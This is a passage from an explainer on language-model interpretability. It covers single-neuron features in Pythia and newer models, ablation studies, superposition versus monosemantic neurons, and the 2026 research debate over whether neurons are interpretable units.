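The neuron affects predictions by two routes. Its output directly raises the probability of common German tokens in the final prediction. It also lets neurons in later layers recognise frequent German sequences and predict how they continue, which they do only when the German neuron is active. To separate the routes, Quirke and colleagues ablated the neuron while restoring all later layers to their normal activations, so any remaining damage to the predictions had to come from the direct route.

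The researchers then picked out 189 three-token sequences that depend heavily on the indirect route. Ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss on these sequences. Because the researchers chose sequences that depend on the neuron, we can't infer much from this increase about German text in general.

Quirke and colleagues suspect that this arrangement reduces interference, though they did not test this. Neurons that recognise word sequences probably respond to many different inputs, and switching them off outside German text removes a large share of their mistaken activations. If they are right, a dedicated neuron in one layer makes it easier for features to share neurons in another, much as knowing the type of text would let features of Python code and romance novels share neurons.

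Snapshots of the model during training show that a high probe score is poor evidence that the model relies on a neuron. At some point in training, 229 neurons could distinguish German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85. Most lost this ability soon afterwards, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss. Neuron 669 reached an F1 of 0.9 by the 13th snapshot, yet ablating it at the 20th raised the loss by only 0.4%, and the model came to rely on it much later.

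### Languages in newer models

In larger and more recent models, a language seems to involve many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found many language-specific neurons spread through Llama 3.1 8B, but none that controlled the output language on its own. They estimated that the top French neuron contributed about 3% to the model's answers on French prompts and the top German neuron about 5% on German prompts, though one Hindi neuron reached 24%.

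In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) tested three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on English, Spanish, Chinese and code. They called a neuron selective if one of these four accounted for more than 60% of its average activity, which was true of 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons. Zeroing the 2% of neurons that most favoured a language raised the loss on that language by an average of 1.8 to 3.4 more than zeroing random neurons did, and had almost no effect on the other languages.

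The damage was largest in the largest model, the reverse of the trend in Pythia. But Armstrong and colleagues removed a fixed share of each model's neurons (2%, or about 9,000 in Mistral 7B), whereas the Pythia experiment removed a single French neuron from each model. Armstrong and colleagues' three models also come from different developers, so they differ in more than size.

The same study examined 939,008 neurons and found none selective for academic subjects such as biomedicine or the humanities. Yet a classifier given many activations could identify the subject more than 85% of the time. So not every property of a whole text gets dedicated neurons. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that languages get them because different languages use largely different tokens, while questions about biology and physics are both in English and share much of their vocabulary.

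Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, warn against choosing neurons by their activity. In Llama 2 7B, they zeroed neurons that an earlier method had picked because they were more often active in Vietnamese. The model's score on a Vietnamese reading test rose from 37% to 38%. When they instead chose neurons by their estimated contribution to the output, the score fell to 22%. English and Chinese scores fell too, by about a fifth, so these neurons matter most for Vietnamese but also contribute to other languages. For Chinese, their method did worse than zeroing random neurons.

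Armstrong and colleagues chose their neurons by activity and still damaged the model enormously. Their result may differ partly because they measured loss on running text, where every token counts, while Le and Li measured answers to exam-style questions.

Programming languages are harder to separate. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) uses the activity-based method that Le and Li criticise, and reports difficulty finding neurons specific to C# or Java, which closely resemble other languages. In CodeLlama 7B, zeroing the neurons it did find for programming languages had little effect on the model's predictions. The Go neuron in Pythia 1B may therefore be an unusually clean case.

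### Facts and falsehood

Gurnee and colleagues also found single neurons that track facts about named people, including their gender and whether they are alive. The probes used only the activations on the surname, which reduces the risk that they just detected a first name. The group then gave the model a few worked examples and asked it to classify people by gender, occupation or whether they were alive. Ablating the neurons one at a time, to test whether the model uses them, barely changed its answers.

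"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" offers two explanations. Earlier layers may have already worked out the fact, and the neuron only responds to it, or other neurons may do the same job. Ablating a whole group of these neurons would help to decide between the two. The answers should get worse if the neurons are redundant, but not if they only respond to a fact that is already in the residual stream, where later layers can still read it.

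The search for a "falsehood" neuron failed at an earlier stage, because sparse probes did poorly at distinguishing true completions of factual statements from false ones. Accuracy kept rising until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. The usual procedure kept only 1,024 neurons per layer, so the improvement may have stopped there because the probe had no more neurons to use. Gurnee and colleagues think even this probe detected a general sign of confusion when a sentence ends unexpectedly, rather than falsehood.

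Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) had more success with a different approach in *Truth Neurons*. They gave six models questions with one true and one false answer, and looked for units that pushed the model towards the true one. Zeroing between 35 and 655 such units lowered accuracy in all six models. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing 37 of them lowered accuracy from 62% to 43%, while zeroing 37 random units made no difference.

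This does not overturn the 2023 result. Li and colleagues zeroed parts of attention layers as well as MLP neurons, and they selected these units for their effect on a choice between two answers, while the 2023 probe tried to recognise false statements from activations. A model that had only lost its ability to tell true from false should score near 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The accuracy was 43%, so the intervention probably had some other effect as well.

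### How sparsity changes with model size

Gurnee and colleagues compared the seven Pythia models using their sweeps from 256 neurons down to one. The score falls steeply over a sweep if a feature needs many neurons, but hardly at all if the feature has its own neuron. They used the best layer in each model and averaged the scores over the features in each category.

Representations of programming languages and facts about people became sparser as models grew, and some of these features had a single neuron that detected them well only in the larger models. Representations of parts of speech and word pairs hardly changed. For some of the simplest features of the text's appearance, the smallest models seemed to have the sparsest representations. Individual features varied, and some gained or lost such a neuron between model sizes with no clear pattern.

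Gurnee and colleagues attribute these results mainly to two processes. One comes from the quantization model of scaling, which Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. In this model, networks learn features roughly in order of how much each reduces the loss, and larger networks learn more of them. Features for parts of speech come early in this order, so even the 70M model has them, while features for a person's occupation come later.

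The other process is neuron splitting, in which a larger model replaces one broad neuron with several narrow ones. In the paper's example, a small model might have one neuron for all text in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code, and shouting in internet posts.

Splitting a feature across several neurons makes it look less sparse when probed. Suppose that, of 100 capitalised tokens, 50 are abbreviations, 30 are constants and 20 are shouting. A single neuron that detects all capitals perfectly has an F1 of 1. If a larger model instead has a perfect neuron for each type, the best of them detects 50 of the 100 tokens with no false positives, for an F1 of 0.67. A probe that uses all three neurons has an F1 of 1. The larger model therefore scores lower at $k=1$ even though it makes finer distinctions.

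Together, the two processes can explain almost any result. A rising score can reflect a newly learned feature, a falling one can reflect splitting, and a flat one can reflect a feature that every model has already learned. Gurnee and colleagues suggest testing for splitting directly by predicting a broad neuron's activation from the sum of a few narrow neurons' activations, but they leave this to future work.

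Part of the trend may also arise because larger models have more neurons to choose from. The 70M model has six layers of 2,048 neurons each, while the 6.9B model has 32 layers of 16,384. The best match for a label will tend to be better when there are more candidates, even by chance. This can't explain the whole trend, because it should also have improved the scores for parts of speech and word pairs.

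The German neuron also complicates the quantization model, which holds that any ability consists of parts that a network learns abruptly. Pythia 70M learned the German neuron and the German word sequences abruptly and at about the same time, although Quirke and colleagues note that a scheduled change in the learning rate may have caused this. The connection between the two then formed gradually and did not noticeably improve Pythia's predictions. They do not think this refutes the quantization model.

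### Which neurons recur across training runs

A dedicated neuron that reflects something about language, and not an accident of one training run, should reappear when the model is trained again from a different random start. In a 2024 study of universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2 trained from different random starts. For each neuron, they found the neuron in each other version whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. From each of these correlations they subtracted the highest correlation found among random mixtures of neurons, and they counted a neuron as universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

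Only 4.16% of neurons in GPT-2 Small passed the threshold, along with 1.23% in GPT-2 Medium and 1.26% in Pythia 160M. The threshold is arbitrary, but the conditions favoured matches because the versions of each model shared the same design and training data. The neurons that passed were usually easy to interpret, and they include a context neuron for medical text. Few individual neurons would match if different training runs represented the same features with different combinations of neurons, so the low share does not mean that the remaining neurons are random.

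In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that the share of universal neurons in GPT-2 Small grew from 4.7% to 5.7% between a quarter and three quarters of the way through training. More than 80% of universal neurons stayed universal from one snapshot to the next. They also report that zeroing all of these neurons severely disrupted the model's predictions, while zeroing all the others had very little effect. That would make about 94% of the model's MLP neurons nearly dispensable, which is hard to believe without a replication.

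## Whether the results show superposition

The word-pair neurons and the French neuron are findings about particular neurons and features. Superposition is a claim about a whole layer, and Gurnee and colleagues reach it by argument, not by measurement. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Models detect more features than they have neurons.
2. Neurons are meaningful units, and training would tend to give each feature its own neuron if there were enough of them.
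3. So when early layers encode features across shared neurons, the reason is a shortage of neurons, and not that the features happen to lie along some rotated set of axes.

### Do features outnumber neurons?

Gurnee and colleagues consider this evident and give the example of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with about 5 million neurons that probably stores facts about more than 5 million people. A name takes at least two tokens, and neither "John" nor "Smith" reveals much about a particular John Smith. The model therefore needs a nonlinear step to detect the combination before it can add facts about the person.

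If every person needs a separate feature, GPT-3 has more features than neurons, so at least one of its layers must too. But the example doesn't show which layer, and GPT-3 isn't one of the seven models in the study. The study tested 21 word pairs on the early layers of Pythia 1B, which have 8,192 neurons each, but didn't count how many features each layer detects.

A model also may not need a separate feature for every person. Ten neurons for yes-or-no properties, such as being alive or being a politician, have 1,024 possible patterns, so a model can tell apart far more people than it has neurons. The model still has to get from a name to those properties, and most names reveal little about them. If each neuron in that step is used for many unrelated names, the model is sharing neurons as superposition predicts, but the GPT-3 example can't show that this happens.

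Counting features would need care, because a probe can read out features that the model never computed. Suppose a layer had 2,000 neurons that each detect one previous word and 2,000 that each detect one current word. A probe could add the "social" neuron to the "security" neuron and set a threshold that the sum exceeds only when both are active. The same method would work for all 4 million pairs, so the layer would seem to hold 4 million features in 4,000 neurons, even though each neuron has a single meaning. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same problem with a probe that adds "red" and "triangle" and appears to find a "red triangle" feature. Their word-pair neurons avoid this problem because each one, on its own, mostly does not respond to near misses. The natural test would be to count how many word pairs have such neurons in one layer.

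Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a well-trained transformer near the limit of its capacity to have something like superposition in the residual stream but not among its MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. The residual stream also needs compression much more. In Pythia 1B, for example, 131,072 neurons write to a stream with only 2,048 entries.

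Linsefors also cites a result close to a count of features. VPD, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire for splitting a model's weights into components, finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If that holds generally, the first premise of the 2023 argument fails. That depends on whether VPD finds components for very rare features, which are the most likely to share neurons.

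The weight signature of early layers fits this view too, since it may just reflect a crowded residual stream. The "social security" neurons fit less easily, because Linsefors would need another explanation for why three neurons have so many unrelated triggers.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), at Anthropic, still assume that neurons are polysemantic, with each contributing to several features. But they set out to measure interference between components of a one-layer transformer that communicate through the narrow residual stream. Linsefors accepts that kind of crowding, so the paper is stronger evidence that researchers still hold the older view than that the view is right.

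### Would features line up with neurons if they could?

Single neurons predicted word pairs better than random mixtures of neurons did, which is good evidence that neurons aren't arbitrary axes. But the argument for superposition depends on a stronger claim, that each feature would get its own neuron if the layer had enough of them. Gurnee and colleagues say it would be surprising if training didn't produce this, because features that share a neuron interfere with each other when they pass through its GELU. This is reasonable, but they don't test it in a layer known to have enough neurons.

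*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists reasons other than superposition that a neuron might respond to unrelated things. Features may be at right angles to each other but not line up with individual neurons, or the model may represent them nonlinearly.

One negative result from 2023 shows that some information is spread across many neurons. Probes could detect particular prefixes and suffixes fairly accurately when they used many neurons, but not when they used only a few. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a prefix is a property of a single token, so the token embedding already contains it and no MLP layer has to compute it. If so, features should align with neurons only where a layer processes them.

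### Unions and compositions

If a probe fails with one neuron but succeeds with several, the feature may be in superposition, or it may be a union of narrower features that each have their own neuron. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that each responded to the names of one kind of athlete. Any one of these neurons would detect athletes in general poorly, but all of them together would do it well, even without superposition.

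(Even the narrower labels were wrong. When the group averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, most of these turned out to be neurons for a sport in general, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada.)

A model could instead represent "living female soccer player" by composition, with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. A probe for this feature would again do badly with one neuron and well with three.

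| Encoding | Neurons active on one example | What each neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Union ("athlete") | One of several | One kind of athlete |
| Composition ("living female soccer player") | All three | One broad property, such as being alive |
| Superposition ("social security") | All three | Many unrelated phrases |

Checking which neurons are active together can therefore rule out a union but not a composition. It rules out a union for "social security", because all three neurons respond to the phrase. Ruling out composition requires looking at each neuron's other triggers and judging that they are unrelated. It is hard to think of a property that "prime factors" shares with "International Coven". Still, Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron faceted, not polysemantic, if its triggers share a meaning, as knives, forks and spoons do, and they acknowledge that this distinction is subjective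 and that they have no formal test for it. Much of the 2026 dispute is about where to draw this line.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" also leaves out features that a model builds up over several layers, though it says models almost certainly combine superposition with this kind of composition.

### One family of models, and only yes-or-no features

Gurnee and colleagues doubt that their results are peculiar to Pythia, but they don't rule it out. All seven models learned from the same text, and all have the same simple kind of MLP layer. The Llama and Qwen models in the 2026 studies use gated MLPs, where a neuron multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream:

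$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_g \cdot x)\,(w_u \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the rescaled residual stream, and SiLU is a curve much like GELU. The first factor acts as a gate. When it is near zero, the neuron is off, and when it is large, the second factor can make the activation strongly positive or strongly negative. A Pythia neuron's activation can't be strongly negative, because GELU never falls below about −0.17. A gated neuron therefore has two "poles", one for each sign, and each pole can have its own triggers.

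Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have let models represent more features without making their activations less sparse. If they are right, neurons in newer models could each respond mostly to one feature, even though neurons in Pythia's early layers do not.

The 2023 study may also have sampled the features most likely to share neurons. Every probe in it tested for a yes-or-no feature, and these are easier to superpose than continuous ones. In toy models, no more than about five continuous features tended to share two dimensions, while memorised yes-or-no items packed much more tightly. Gurnee and colleagues aren't confident that their findings extend to continuous features.

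### How many neurons a behaviour needs

The most careful of the 2026 studies concerns circuits, the sets of components that produce a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured its preference for "have" over "has". They estimated how much each neuron contributed, kept the top contributors, and fixed all other neurons at their average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the preference almost completely. A circuit of the same size made of SAE units preserved it no better.

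Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the output of the MLP layer. There is no particular reason to expect individual entries of that output, or of the residual stream, to be meaningful. Using the activations inside the layer instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The result from Arora and colleagues doesn't contradict the 2023 findings. They measured how many neurons a behaviour needs, while superposition concerns how many features share a neuron. A code that uses three polysemantic neurons for "social security" is also sparse, since the phrase needs only three neurons.

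Their second case study is more relevant. They traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the circuit includes early neurons with readable labels, such as one in the first layer that responds mainly to Houston. But they picked 23 of the circuit's 257 neurons because the automatically generated descriptions were meaningful, so the selection is weak evidence about typical early neurons.

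### How many jobs a neuron has

Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports preliminary audits of how many features each neuron represents in Qwen3-32B. About 90% of neuron poles had one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role expands in small steps to related inputs. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked at the neuron only after training might well think its triggers were unrelated.

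This is a rival to the 2023 interpretation because it doesn't require a shortage of neurons. Cammarata also retrained an improved version of InceptionV1, an image model, over a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions were coarser, such as one for many kinds of car, but they didn't mix unrelated things. When the improved design had the same size and training data as the original, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues expected that attempts to remove superposition would either hide it or make models less competitive.

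The 90% figure is rough, as Cammarata says. It varies with depth in the network and with how many weak activations the auditor includes. Counting poles instead of neurons also raises it, since a neuron with one function on its positive side and an unrelated one on its negative side counts as two clean poles.

The comparison depends most on how weak activations are treated. Neuron 111 in Pythia 70M, the main example of polysemanticity from 2023, has most of its strongest activations on one German word stem, so someone who checked only those could easily conclude that it has one main function. But the code for "social security" relies on activations weaker than those some other phrases produce in the same neurons.

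Pythia's published training snapshots would allow a direct test. If neuron 111 developed through recursive generalization, it should have started responding to its triggers one after another, each related in some way to an earlier one. Under superposition, it could have started responding to any rare trigger at any time.

### Whether weak activations matter

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give a reason to ignore weak activations. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP layers into many small networks and sends each token to a few of them. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these networks raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role whose effects dominated those of the others.

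However, any one word pair is rare in ordinary text, so a model could lose its ability to recognise many of them with little change in the average loss. Measuring the loss just after these pairs would be more informative.

The same group had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. From these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But a test against random text can miss rare extra triggers, as with the 2023 neuron for paper titles. A harder test used the descriptions to predict a neuron's activations token by token. For strong activations, the predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

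### What a neuron adds to the output

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) cites the 2023 study among the reasons that researchers moved away from neurons. Shone and Dunlap judge a neuron by what it contributes to the model's output. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

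Their example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name "John". It does so both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is John the Evangelist. The neuron is polysemantic in terms of the inputs that activate it, but it has one simple effect on the output. So a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs without the model confusing them, provided that the same output is useful for all of them.

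This might explain the word-pair neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Neuron 111 therefore adds the same vector for "prime factors" as for "International Coven". If the neuron is like the "John" neuron, that vector should be useful after both phrases. If the layer uses a superposed code, the vector should contain a little of the meaning of every phrase the neuron helps to encode, and only the sum over several neurons should be clear. A vector made of hundreds of faint meanings would probably look like noise rather than "two unrelated concepts".

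Shone and Dunlap's measuring tool is also weakest in early layers, where the 2023 evidence comes from. They read a neuron's output with the J-lens, which estimates the concepts a vector will promote in later layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that noisy gradients from some token positions corrupt this estimate. Their improved version includes a correction that other researchers designed to make the lens more faithful in early layers.

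None of the main figures from these studies is for early layers alone. The 2023 study found most of its superposition in roughly the first quarter of the layers, so a model could have heavily shared neurons there and still score well when averaged over all layers.

Later work by Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent related concepts. This favours redundancy as the reason zeroing single neurons for facts about people barely affected Pythia's answers.

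### Neurons per token

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post (inneratom-ai, 2026), disputes the view that neurons are sparse and tidy. It reports how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

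This may seem to clash with the 2023 finding that larger models need fewer neurons per feature on average. Ignoring any sharing, though, the quantities are related by

$$\text{neurons per token} = \text{features per token} \times \text{neurons per feature}$$

so both trends can hold if larger models detect many more features in each token. The count therefore shows that larger models are harder to read in full, not that their neurons mix unrelated features.

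The post raises a more specific doubt about Tigges and colleagues, whose test left untouched the "shared expert", a network in each layer that processes every token. Counting the shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not the 7.8% that the original figure implies. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens before they reached those neurons. inneratom-ai hasn't checked whether the same is true of the Qwen model.

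### Are features directions?

Both sides of this dispute mostly assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that a stronger activation in that direction means more of the feature. Gurnee and colleagues favour this assumption because models mostly add and multiply, which makes directions easy to use, but they call the evidence for it slim.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives two counterexamples from steering, the practice of adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In the first, a single vector steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly Hewitt applied it. In the second, two vectors each steered towards one task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

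If one direction can mean four things at four strengths, a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions without any overlapping directions, and the number of directions no longer equals the number of features. But Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so they show what a model can be made to do, not necessarily what it does on ordinary text. Hewitt sees no reason to consider other methods' vectors more natural than these, but accepts that some directions may behave linearly.

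An earlier case is another reason to be cautious about calling a feature nonlinear. Researchers trained a model to predict moves in the board game Othello and could read the state of the board from its activations only with nonlinear probes. A follow-up found that linear probes worked when the labels were "current player's piece" and "opponent's piece" instead of "black" and "white".

Neuron 111 could also represent different things at different activation strengths, if later layers treat its strong activations on the German word stem differently from its moderate ones on other phrases. Setting the neuron to several fixed values and recording how the model's predictions change would show whether it does.
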